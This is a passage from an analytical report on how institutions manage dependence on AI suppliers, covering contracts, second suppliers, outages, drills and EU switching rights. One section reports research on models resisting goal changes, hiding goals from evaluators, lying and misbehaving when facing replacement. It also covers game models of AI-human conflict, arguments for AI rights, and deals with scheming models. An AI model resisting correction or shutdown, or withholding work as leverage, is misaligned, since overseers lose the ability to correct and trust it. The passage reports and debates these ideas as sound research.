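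Both groups got the open publishing they had asked for, but only after going without new articles, one for about two years and the other for about five. Researchers could still read most older articles and could ask authors for copies of new ones. Acting together may also have made it easier to hold out, since no campus had to explain to its staff why a neighbouring one still had access. Elsevier also needed these researchers, because they wrote and reviewed the articles it sold. The insurers have no similar stock of old work to rely on. They could not leave claims unprocessed for two years, so they would need a second supplier before holding out.

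The US government began buying software as a single customer in April 2025, under a programme called OneGov. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google asked for 47 cents per agency. In September, xAI offered 18 months of Grok for 42 cents.

These prices are far below what it costs to run the models, so no split of the gains from a single year could produce them. The developers must have expected something later, such as renewals at a normal price from agencies that had arranged their work around a model. Farrell and Klemperer describe this pattern, in which suppliers pay to win customers they hope to lock in. The government's size made it worth competing for, but a nominal first-year price doesn't show what agencies will pay once they depend on the product. Central purchasing also gave one office power over every agency's supply.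 After President Trump's order in February 2026, the office that runs OneGov ended Anthropic's deal for all agencies at once.

### People whose work feeds AI

Developers depend on people as well as chips, since models learn from what people write and do. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and others bargain with developers through organisations that represent them. They argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, however much it cost to produce. They expect AI to make this worse, because it extracts value from public information so efficiently that people may stop producing new information or keep it secret.

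The organisations would negotiate over payment, permitted uses and reporting. Many of their members would be independent businesses, which lack the antitrust protection that employees' unions have, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to declare such bargaining lawful. As alternatives, they consider direct regulation, which they expect to be slow and vulnerable to lobbying, and open models, which they expect to help less if the best closed models stay ahead or only rich companies can afford to use the open ones.

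Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, show why it matters whether people sell their data together. In their model, an employer can train AI on records of its employees' work. This improves the employer's outside option, because a post now produces something even when nobody fills it. Suppose two employees each produce work worth $100 and split that value equally with the employer. An AI trained on either employee's records could produce $40 worth of work in each post. The employer's gain from employing a person then falls to $60, and each employee's wage falls from $50 to $30.

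Letting each employee sell their own records would not help these two. The records are interchangeable, so the employer needs only one set, and neither employee can get a good price. If they own the records jointly and bargain together, the employer can't get the AI without their agreement, so they can keep their $50 and ask for a share of whatever the AI adds.

In the accompanying survey, 70% of those who had learned that records of their work could train AI favoured the right to sell their own data individually, which in the model can leave them worse off than if AI did not exist. A later version of the study, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, offered participants $10 for their past survey answers. Of those who had watched a video about training AI on work records, 41% refused, compared with 25% of those who had watched a similar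 video that left this out. The participants were regular survey-takers, who may have been thinking of their own side income. The model also assumes that employees who own data jointly will agree among themselves.

In *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, Prewitt (2025) argues that an organisation of data producers needs unique data and the right to overrule its members, as a union does in a strike. Silver would call these marketplace power and associational power. The organisation is unlikely to have much workplace power, because a finished model keeps working when people stop supplying data. They can withhold only the data for future models, so a developer would feel the loss slowly.

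Institutions produce such data too. The insurer's corrected claims decisions are exactly what a developer needs to improve a model for insurance. If A may train on them, it can sell the improved model to the insurer's competitors. A group of insurers that kept these records to itself would have something besides money to offer A, and could train its own model on them.

### Employees of the developers

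The people who build frontier models have rare skills, and rival developers compete to hire them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman. He was back within five days. The employees had an excellent outside option because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and nearly all of them joined the threat, so few were left to free-ride on the others.

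Employees' objections to military work have had mixed results. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract expire. In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. They warned that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other by using each one's fear that the other would give in.

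OpenAI signed with the Pentagon anyway. Altman said the agreement included similar limits, and after public criticism the company tightened its wording on surveillance within days. The letter may have contributed to the change, but so may customers cancelling their subscriptions. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, but Google reportedly reached a classified agreement with the Pentagon.

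The 2026 signatories made an appeal but did not threaten to stop work, so their letters are a weak test of what employees could achieve. Even a successful refusal at one company would have left the Pentagon free to buy from another. To prevent that, employees at all the leading developers would have to act at the same time.

Their leverage may also be shrinking. Anthropic's agents already work far more hours in total than its employees do. A developer whose agents can keep its services running has a fallback like the one that defeated the air traffic controllers, unless the agents also refuse to work. Staff who decide what to train next, or who can tell when a training run has gone wrong, are harder to replace, and a few dozen of them could probably delay a new model more than a thousand salespeople could.

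## Whether AI systems could bargain for themselves

A developer can use its agents to keep services running through a staff strike only if the agents keep working. Models already decline some tasks. Could AI systems themselves, rather than the companies that own them, gain better terms by refusing to work? If so, the insurer in the earlier examples would depend on a party outside its contract with developer A.

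To bargain for themselves, AI systems would have to meet four conditions. They would need lasting aims that differ from their owner's, and some way to withhold effort. Enough copies would have to act together for the owner to notice the lost work, and the owner would have to find them expensive to replace. An "aim" here is a result that a system reliably acts to bring about, whether or not the system is conscious. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of the AI safety group Redwood Research takes the similar view that a system only has to act as though it can make deals.

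### Aims and refusals

Some evidence supports the first condition. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites tests in which models resisted attempts to change their goals or hid their goals from evaluators. But a model that resists retraining in a staged test may have no lasting preference about its work. Evidence about what models would want in return is more limited. Transformer mentions anecdotes of Claude using free tokens to draw fractals. When its reporter asked Claude Opus 4.8 what it would want from a deal, the model chose credibility with people over tangible rewards, but added that it could not tell whether the answer reflected anything real.

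Models can decline work, and developers publish rules on when they may. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude refuse tasks it judges seriously unethical, as a conscientious objector would. The constitution forbids sabotage and deliberately poor work, and warns against using refusals as leverage for wider influence. OpenAI's Model Spec bars its models from pursuing self-preservation or gathering resources as ends in themselves. Training does not guarantee that a model will follow these rules.

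In ordinary use, refusals seem to be uncommon. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude strongly resisted the user's values in about 3% of some 300,000 conversations that involved value judgements, typically when people wanted unethical content. The figure is old and comes from a chat product, so it may not apply to agents. A separate classifier, rather than the model itself, blocks some requests, as with Fable 5. There is no well-documented case of a model in ordinary use withholding work it would otherwise do until it got better terms.

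### When every copy refuses at once

Copies of a model can refuse together without agreeing to, because they have the same parameters and often receive the same instructions. Suppose an update makes A's model treat a phrase in the insurer's standing instructions as a sign of fraud. Every request contains the phrase, so every copy would decline, whereas a claims handler who misread it would delay only their own claims.

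This makes an average refusal rate a poor guide to risk. If the model declines 1% of its 8,000 daily claims at random, staff have about 80 extra claims a day, which they can easily settle in overtime. If it instead declines every claim on one day in 100 and none on the others, the average is the same, but the insurer ends that day with 7,000 unprocessed claims even after overtime, and clearing them takes another seven working days.

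Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a weakness. It has the same effect as a strike, but the insurer has nobody to settle with. Strikers agree on a demand and return to work when the employer meets it, whereas these copies have asked for nothing, and the insurer can end the stoppage by rewording one phrase.

Copies of an AI system could in principle coordinate without communicating, if each expected the others to reason as it did. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites early research in which signals of similarity led language models to cooperate. This falls far short of showing that copies could jointly hold out against an owner. Bargaining also requires a representative who can make commitments for the rest, and Transformer notes that a deal with one chat session may not bind any other.

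The systems are furthest from meeting the last condition. A developer can restore an earlier version, retrain the model or release a new one, and has good reason to. Salib and Goldstein observe that a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. An owner would therefore see a model that held out for better terms as a defective product. GPT-4o temporarily returned to ChatGPT because users protested, not because the model refused to do anything.

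### A game between people and AI systems

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that this readiness to replace AI systems will become dangerous. Their argument is about future systems that have roughly human ability, goals of their own and some chance of winning a conflict. They say today's systems are too weak to qualify, so the argument is still conjecture.

They model the conflict as a game with two players, people and AI systems. They treat all the copies as one player, which they consider reasonable if the copies have identical goals and can coordinate. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, "attacking" includes switching a system off or retraining it. The payoffs are illustrative:

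| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, attacking brings a side 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

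In the model, a ban on deleting AI systems prevents a fight under some payoffs but not others. The ban gives the AI part of what people gain when they exploit it and it obeys. If that gain is 5,000 and 1,500 of it goes to the AI, the AI does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000. People keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work. The AI would need at least 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with at most 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone, and it would then attack. The AI would also have reason to doubt a promise that costs people money to keep.

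Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much as companies can. Contracts help because both sides gain from a trade. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A court could enforce a small trade like this, but it could not enforce a contract not to fight, because the winner would control the courts. The AI must also be able to own what it earns, or its owner could take the computing time back.

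Suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could get by attacking, and it can go on trading. Each side then does better by cooperating, as long as it expects the other to cooperate. If it expects an attack, it still does better to attack, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people grant the rights early, while they could still take the work for nothing, to show that they mean to cooperate.

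### Objections and replies

The result depends on how long the trading lasts. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would just mean more trades. But if each trade has a fixed chance of being the last, the expected total cannot exceed 3 divided by that chance, which is below 5,000 whenever the chance is above 0.06%. At one trade a day, a 0.06% chance per trade amounts to about a 20% chance each year that the relationship ends. More frequent or more valuable trades would make cooperation easier to sustain, but a system that expects to be replaced soon has little reason to wait.

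For trade to work, people also need something to sell to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein use the theory of comparative advantage to argue that they could have it. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves $200 by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to look after its servers even if it could do that better itself. If it were short of energy, which people also need, it might do better without them. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the podcast host Daniel Filan objected that wages might fall below what people need to live, or that explaining a job to them might cost more than it was worth. Salib agreed that both could happen, but argued that trade would at least bring AI systems under the law in the meantime, while people could still influence what came next.

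Filan also asked who would pay to build a system that could refuse to work for its maker. Salib accepted that full rights could make AI development unprofitable. As an alternative, he suggested that a system might owe its maker perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had earned a hundredfold return. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers a milder arrangement, in which AI agents act through a company that people own. The owners might pay the agents "salaries" by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further and would give AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights and the computing they need. A system with those rights could leave its developer and sell its labour directly to the insurer, giving it the outside option that today's models lack.

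The most serious objection is that property could make an AI powerful enough to win a conflict it would otherwise have avoided or lost. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk, but would deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves freely and forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. They argue that rights would at worst delay a conflict, since their model predicts an immediate one without rights. This argument depends on the model's prediction, which rests on invented payoffs. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers a related worry by arguing that existing law balances rights against safety and would still allow people to switch off a dangerous system after due process.

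### Offers to today's models

Some researchers want to try agreements with AI systems without waiting for new laws. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with systems that secretly pursue their own aims, to help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous successors. For example, a developer might offer such a system money or computing time for evidence that a model had tampered with a safety test.

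In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried something similar with Claude 3 Opus. According to Transformer, they let the model object to tasks it did not want to do, in some cases also offering to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose, and looked at whether this stopped it from lying to them. Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid out $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objection to Fish, who is responsible for model welfare. The trial showed that an offer can affect what a model does, but not that the model wanted money. Since the researchers set the terms, it also did not test whether Claude could hold out for better ones.

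A model also has good reason to distrust such offers. Researchers often test models in invented situations, and Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that people's control over models makes it hard for models to judge a promise. Models also face a hold-up problem, because the developer can retrain a model and keep the payment once the model has revealed its aims. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* offers wording that developers could adopt to make their promises believable. Even an honest developer may be unable to keep its promises, because, as *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* notes, no company can be sure that it will have the power to reward an old model in the distant future. Payment could also backfire, since a model offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own scheming might scheme to have evidence to sell.

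In November 2025 Anthropic promised, without asking for anything in return, to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its preferences before retirement, but not to act on those preferences. One reason for these promises was that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. This is the closest any developer has come to changing its terms because of how its models behave, although no model had demanded it.

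### What people lose when institutions need them less

If AI labour makes strikes less effective, the power workers lose does not automatically pass to the AI systems. A strike by the insurer's claims staff would once have stopped every claim, but with AI handling 80% of them, it would stop only 20%. The insurer's managers and developer A, which now controls most of the work, both gain from this.

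*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to all of society. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. States have educated their citizens and given them political rights in part because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies would need its citizens less, much as some oil states do. If AI also did the work of the police and the army, the government would lose officials who could refuse an order.

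The effects could reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people could spend the money on lobbying against limits. The outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe could come about without any AI system planning them or bargaining for anything. In the milder one, people stay well off but have little say. In the worst, they cannot afford land, energy or food.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* raises a good objection. It accepts that states may care less about citizens whose work they do not need, but argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the people who run governments and AI companies keep their power. The result is rule by a small group, and the citizens' loss of leverage gives little reason to expect that group to lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition forces leaders to hand over decisions, since those who insist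 on human oversight fall behind. That is plausible for a company with many rivals, but less so for a government that can change the rules. Most citizens would lose a similar amount of leverage either way, but limits on the owners of AI would matter more if the critics are right, and limits on what those owners delegate to it would matter more if Kulveit and colleagues are.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument leaves out organised opposition. The argument includes feedback that makes the decline worse but none that would slow it, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how others used them. Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But opposition is likely to work best while employers and governments still need people.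 Most of them probably still do, since few of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen AI change employment at their firms.

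## How an institution can protect itself

Most employers still have staff who can do at least part of the work they give to AI, so they already have part of a fallback. Acting early also saves them money. In the exit model, developer A could charge the insurer from the earlier examples $30 million a year before the insurer built its claims process around A's model, and $50 million a year afterwards. The insurer should settle its contract before it starts building, and prepare its alternatives while the supply is running normally.

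### Before signing

Suppliers' standard terms protect customers only a little. The table compares seven terms worth asking for with what suppliers publish. It draws mainly on OpenAI's May 2025 business contract, which OpenAI replaced in January 2026, and on the December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which lists model retirement dates. The suspension clause comes from Anthropic's June 2025 commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms.

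| Term | Risk it covers | What suppliers publish |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit | A price rise after the institution has built around the model | OpenAI's new list prices take effect 14 days after it posts them, but a signed order can fix a price |
| Reserved capacity | Rationing in a shortage | OpenAI leaves limits on volume and speed to the order or its documentation. Anthropic may suspend service, without liability, if its costs would rise materially or its own vendor cuts it off |
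| Fixed model version | Changed behaviour under the same name | Anthropic sells named versions, but it added a filter to Fable 5 without renaming it |
| Notice before retirement | Too little time to test a replacement | Anthropic gives at least 60 days |
| Limits on new terms of use | A rule that makes the work impossible | OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of changes it considers material. Anthropic offers to email customers about changes |
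| Export of instructions and memory | Loss of material the institution has built up | OpenAI's customers own their inputs and outputs, but it deletes its copies within 30 days of the contract's end |
| Help on exit | A supply that stops before the move is finished | OpenAI's contract has no such term, and the right to use the service ends immediately |

A customer should put any protection it negotiates into the signed order. Under OpenAI's contract, the order overrides the other documents, and later changes to the standard terms mostly don't affect it. The contract also cancels earlier promises, so a salesperson's assurance isn't binding unless it is in the order.

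The insurer's bill can rise even if the contract limits the price per token. If a new version of A's model reasons for longer and uses 30% more tokens on each claim, the insurer pays 30% more at the same price per token. A limit on the cost of settling a standard batch of claims would protect against this. It should be a ceiling rather than a fixed price, so that the insurer can benefit if AI prices keep falling.

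Notice periods can shrink. In about autumn 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice for most models in an earlier version of its *Model Deprecations* page. It gave customers 189 days' notice before retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, but is giving them only 60 days before it retires Opus 4.5 in January 2027. Longer notice would be expensive because, as Anthropic explains, the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with their number.

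Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each model, usually about a year after release. A customer that plans around this date has much more time than one that waits for the formal notice. Customers who buy Claude through a cloud company should check which dates apply to them, because Amazon and Google set their own dates for the services they operate. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts models from many developers, normally emails customers only 14 days before it retires one.

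A right to leave may also be less useful than it looks. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI's customers have five business days to decide whether to end the contract, and must then give 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas found that the five-day limit was still in OpenAI's terms in August 2026. The insurer needs a year to move, so it could not safely use this right without a second supplier. If it did leave, it might also have to pay the rest of any minimum commitment immediately. The 2025 contract exempts only customers who leave "for cause", and does not say whether leaving over an update counts.

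The insurer should therefore ask for a year of continued supply at the existing price after either side ends the contract. It should also ask for a quick way to reverse a mistaken suspension like Belo's, with a named contact, written reasons and a decision within one working day. OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but sets no deadline.

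All these terms cost the supplier something. To reserve capacity, for example, it may have to leave machines idle, so it will want a higher price or a longer commitment in return. Small customers may have to accept the standard contract or buy through a group.

### Why a contract cannot cover everything

A customer could not specify everything a changing model will do, even if it got every term it asked for. Suppose A promises that each new version will decide at least 95% of 3,000 hidden past claims correctly, and only 30 of those are flood claims. If a new version gets 80% of flood claims right instead of 95%, its overall score falls by 0.15 percentage points, so it could easily still pass.

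A separate test for floods would solve only that problem. The insurer can't list every kind of claim in advance, and next year's fraudsters may try something nobody has seen. A also can't promise to keep the model unchanged, because it may have to fix a security flaw or obey a new law. OpenAI promises only that its services will materially match its documentation, and doesn't guarantee that they will meet a customer's requirements.

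The contract can instead specify what happens after an unforeseen change. It might give the insurer the right to keep the old version until the new one passes the insurer's tests, or to leave without paying the rest of its commitment. Neither right would have kept Fable 5 running after the US government's order in June 2026.

Compensation is a weak substitute for the service. OpenAI's contract excuses it from liability for failures caused by government action or power cuts beyond its reasonable control. The contract also generally excludes lost profits and limits other damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The insurer might recover part of its bill, but probably not the business it lost.

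### A second supplier

The Pentagon's technology chief called it a mistake to have relied on one AI model. For the insurer, the value of having a second supplier ready depends on how much it reduces the cost of switching. If that cost falls from $40 million to $10 million, the price in the exit model falls from $50 million a year to $35 million. Keeping a second supplier ready is therefore worth it if it costs less than $15 million a year, even if the insurer never switches, provided A knows that the insurer could.

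The insurer can prepare to switch by keeping its instructions, test cases and records in its own files, separate from A's model, and by writing its agent software to work with either model. It can also get the rival's model through security and regulatory checks, then use it for a tenth of claims so that staff learn its faults.

Suppose the initial work costs $24 million, or $6 million a year over four years. Updating and retesting the second system costs another $3 million a year, and extra security work costs $1 million a year. The total cost is $10 million a year, which leaves the insurer $5 million a year better off.

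A lost discount could reverse that result. If the insurer moves a tenth of its work, it still buys $31.5 million worth from A. If A then withdraws a 15% volume discount, that work costs about $5.6 million more, and the second supplier costs slightly more than it saves. OpenAI's contract lets the company reduce or remove discounts when a customer lowers its commitment. The insurer can avoid losing the discount this way by committing to less from the start, for example to 80% of the work it expects to have.

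The $15 million saving also depends on the two sides renegotiating every year. With a four-year contract, the lower switching cost saves $15 million over the term, or $3.75 million a year. The insurer could then save money by preparing only in the year before renewal, but it would have no second supplier if A's model failed before then. In the stoppage model, where work stops while the two sides argue, the annual saving is $10 million, so the lower price only covers the cost of preparing.

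A second supplier can keep the work going if the first fails, but it also adds a security risk, because a leak at either one is enough to expose customers' records. If each has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, using both raises the chance of at least one leak to nearly 2%. The insurer can reduce the harm by sending the second supplier only the claims it needs for practice, with names removed.

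### Outages that suppliers share

If two suppliers are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if 0.3 percentage points of each supplier's downtime come from a shared cause, such as an outage at a data centre they both use, both are down about 0.3% of the time, or 27 hours a year. The second supplier still removes more than two-thirds of the downtime, but a third supplier exposed to the same cause would remove almost none of the rest.

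A failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, showed how such a cause can work. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect automated visitors. The software that read the file had a size limit, and it crashed when the larger file spread through the network (Cloudflare, 2025). Traffic was mostly normal after about three hours, and everything was working in less than six. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) listed ChatGPT and OpenAI's video service Sora among the affected applications, and said that Claude had reportedly had problems too.

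Although no model failed, an institution that had bought from two developers to protect itself could still have lost access to both, because customers reached them through the same network.

The cause is less certain for a larger failure on 3 September 2026, when outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

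Anthropic may have been one of those partners, since it rents a SpaceX data centre for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause, but a customer that kept Grok as a backup for Claude should still have asked whether the two ran in the same buildings.

Serious disruptions have become more common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) summarises an analysis of problems American users reported on the site Downdetector. The analysis counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of reports, and found six across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. The growth of these services may explain part of the rise, because more users file more reports of the same fault.

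Before choosing a second supplier, an institution should ask its current supplier and the candidate which clouds, data centres and network companies they use. It should also ask the candidate how much capacity it would guarantee in an emergency. When a large AI service fails, many of its customers will try the same few rivals, and the extra demand could slow or stop those services too.

### Open-weight models and staff in reserve

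An institution can keep an open-weight model running on its own machines as a reserve, so that some of the failures that stop its main system don't also stop the reserve. The model will be somewhat weaker and the institution will have to maintain it, but the reserve can be much smaller than the system it replaces.

Without a reserve, a ten-day stoppage would cost the insurer $2.3 million in payments for late decisions. If a reserve model could process 2,000 claims a day on top of the 3,000 that staff can manage, the longest wait would be five days, which is within the insurer's promise to its customers. A reserve with a quarter of the AI's usual capacity would therefore prevent the whole loss. At $1 million a year, it would pay for itself if such stoppages happened more than once every 2.3 years, even without counting its effect on the price.

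An institution could also rent an open-weight model from a host and pay only for what it uses. This costs almost nothing while the main supplier is working, but the host may have no spare capacity when everyone needs it, or may have retired the model. The institution can reduce these risks by keeping a copy of the weights and a contract with a second host whose service it has tested.

The insurer may also want to train its own small model to sort claims. OpenAI's 2025 contract bans customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, but exempts models that mainly classify or organise data, if the customer does not distribute or sell them. A claims-sorting model could qualify, though one that settled claims might not.

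People are a better reserve for work where the volume is low and a mistake is serious, such as large or disputed claims, or a hospital's urgent scans. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that even specialists can lose skill within months, so the reserve staff need practice. If the insurer gives them 1% of the AI's claims, or 80 a day, at $40 each, the practice costs about $800,000 a year. The insurer can also check the AI regularly by comparing its decisions with the staff's on the same claims.

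Some functions need neither. Marketing drafts can wait, and the insurer can screen for fraud with its old program, as long as someone keeps the program's rules up to date.

### Drills with the AI switched off

An institution can test its fallback by switching the AI off. If the insurer did this for all claims for one day, it would need seven working days of overtime to clear the backlog. It could learn more, with less disruption, by switching the AI off for five days at a branch that receives 5% of claims. Without a reserve model, the branch would build up a backlog of about 1,750 claims. No customer would wait more than three and a half days, and staff across the company could clear the backlog with two days of overtime.

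The staff on duty, rather than a hand-picked team, should run the drill. Managers should record how long the fallback takes to start, how many claims people finish and how many they get wrong. They also need a rule for stopping early if customers are at risk. A hospital should practise on past cases, or have staff work alongside the AI, instead of withdrawing a tool that patients need.

A drill can fail because the fallback depends on the system that has stopped. During Cloudflare's outage, most customers could not log in to their control panel because the login page used a Cloudflare service that was also down. Customers who had planned to use the panel to route traffic around Cloudflare could do so only if they were already logged in. An insurer would have the same problem if its emergency instructions were in a document system that staff could search only through A's model.

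Recovery can fail too. After Cloudflare fixed the file, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel again for almost an hour. A drill should therefore continue until the AI is back and staff have cleared the backlog of work.

A drill can also make an institution overconfident. If the insurer tests each function separately, it won't notice that claims handling and customer chat rely on the same people working overtime. A test on a quiet spring day is weak evidence of how the insurer would cope in the week after a storm. An institution that finds such a problem should correct its inventory of dependence and repeat the drill.

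### When a dispute starts

The institution should first export its instructions, conversation histories and records, because it may lose access without warning. If the supplier has asked for nothing the institution can give, as in a shortage, it should start its fallback plan immediately instead of bargaining.

Legal procedures are usually too slow to keep the work going. OpenAI's 2025 contract requires both sides to try to settle a dispute informally for up to 60 days before either can start arbitration, and the listed exceptions do not include suing to restore service. The insurer would start to miss its deadlines after about seven working days. It should send formal notice early to protect its claim, but plan as if no ruling will come in time.

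Withholding payment is also risky. OpenAI may suspend customers who are behind on their fees, and a customer that disputes a bill must still pay the undisputed part. Moving some live work to the second supplier puts more pressure on A, because A loses revenue and sees that the insurer can leave. The insurer should do this before it threatens to leave, because if it tried afterwards and failed, A would see how dependent the insurer is.

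Staff should also write down what changed and when, and keep the results of their monthly tests. If customers are likely to notice delays, the insurer should warn them early and handle urgent claims first. It should keep a settlement with A possible, since A may have a real safety or capacity problem and the insurer may still want A's model afterwards.

### When to accept dependence

Protection is worth buying if its annual cost is less than the loss it prevents in an average year plus what it saves on the price of AI. A stoppage would cost the insurer $150,000 in fraud losses before the old program took over. If the insurer expects one stoppage every five years, the average loss is $30,000 a year, so a second AI supplier for fraud screening at $500,000 a year would be worth buying only if it also saved the insurer more than $470,000 a year on price.

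Many small institutions should accept dependence for the same reason. A 50-person firm that matches the median business's spending per employee in Ramp's data pays about $9,800 a year for AI. Even if its supplier doubled the price, the firm would probably lose less than it would spend on vetting and maintaining a second supplier. It should still keep its own copies of important files and make sure someone can do the urgent work by hand.

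Dependence can also be reasonable when one model is much better than the rest. A bank that uses Mythos 5 to find flaws in its software might have no equal substitute, but refusing to use the model for that reason would make the bank less safe. If it lost access, it could return to its earlier methods and would keep the repairs it had made. It would be in more danger if it had dismissed the people who knew those methods.

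### Protection that exists only on paper

In Zapier's survey, far more organisations had contingency plans than could lose their main AI vendor without interruption. Some plans may aim only to limit the damage, so the gap doesn't prove that they would fail. An institution should be suspicious of its own protection if it finds any of these signs:

- It has a contract with a second supplier but has sent it no live work in the past three months.
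- Both suppliers sell the same developer's model, or run their models in the same data centre.
- Nobody has loaded the exported instructions into another system and tested them.
- The last test used an older version of the model. Settings can stop working too. In October 2026 Anthropic removed one called "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary, from the latest version of its API.
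- The plan relies on staff who have left, or gives the same people several jobs at once.
- The contract reserves capacity but lets the supplier suspend service without liability when it runs short.
- Only the person who wrote the plan knows how to start the fallback.

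## What governments can do about the supply of AI labour

An insurer can keep a second supplier ready and practise working without AI, but it cannot bring another frontier developer into the market or require developer A to keep serving it. A government might be able to do both. It can also make it easier to leave a supplier, or reduce the harm from a stoppage. The first helps most when the relationship would end if talks failed, and the second when work would stop while the two sides are still negotiating.

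### The right to change provider

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to change provider since 12 September 2025. According to DLA Piper (2025), this right overrides any minimum period in the contract, even if the customer signed before that date. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It then has 30 days to help with the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically impossible, and must keep the service running in the meantime. The customer can extend this transition once, for as long as it thinks it needs.

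A European insurer that needs a year to leave A would benefit a good deal from that extension, which it would otherwise have to negotiate. But the right applies only when the customer decides to leave, so it does not help a customer that the supplier has dropped.

The act covers "data processing services", which include rented infrastructure, platforms and finished software (cloudmagazin, 2026). It does not mention AI models, but a model sold through an API probably qualifies, since the customer draws on shared computing on demand. The act also binds providers outside the EU that serve customers there, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*, so it would cover American developers with EU customers. Customers who leave can take their inputs and outputs, but not the provider's trade secrets. A would therefore keep its model's weights,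 though A and the insurer might argue over parameters that A had fine-tuned on the insurer's claims.

The best-known part of the act limits the fees a provider may charge a departing customer. Until 12 January 2027 the provider may charge no more than its own costs for the move, and after that it may charge nothing (RPC, *The EU Data Act is live*). This will do little for the insurer. If it has 500 terabytes of claims files and its provider charges 9 cents a gigabyte to send them elsewhere, the bill would be $45,000, about a tenth of one per cent of the $40 million that the whole move costs. Langer (2026) similarly argues in *EU Data Act* that proprietary interfaces and data formats keep customers with a provider for longer than fees do. The act requires open interfaces for much software, which should reduce the re-engineering but not the testing.

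According to cloudmagazin, providers may also keep charging for data that moves between two clouds a customer uses at the same time, but only at cost. An institution that permanently uses a second supplier therefore gains less from the ban than one that switches once.

Penalties for leaving early could matter more than the fees. The act allows "proportionate" penalties, but RPC finds almost no indication of what that means. Suppose the insurer has promised to pay A $30 million a year for three years and leaves after one. A penalty of a quarter of the remaining $60 million would add $15 million to the cost of leaving, raising it from $40 million to $55 million. A supplier has a fair reason to want some penalty, because it may have given a discount in return for the commitment and bought computing capacity to meet it. If customers could always leave free of charge, suppliers would offer smaller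 discounts.

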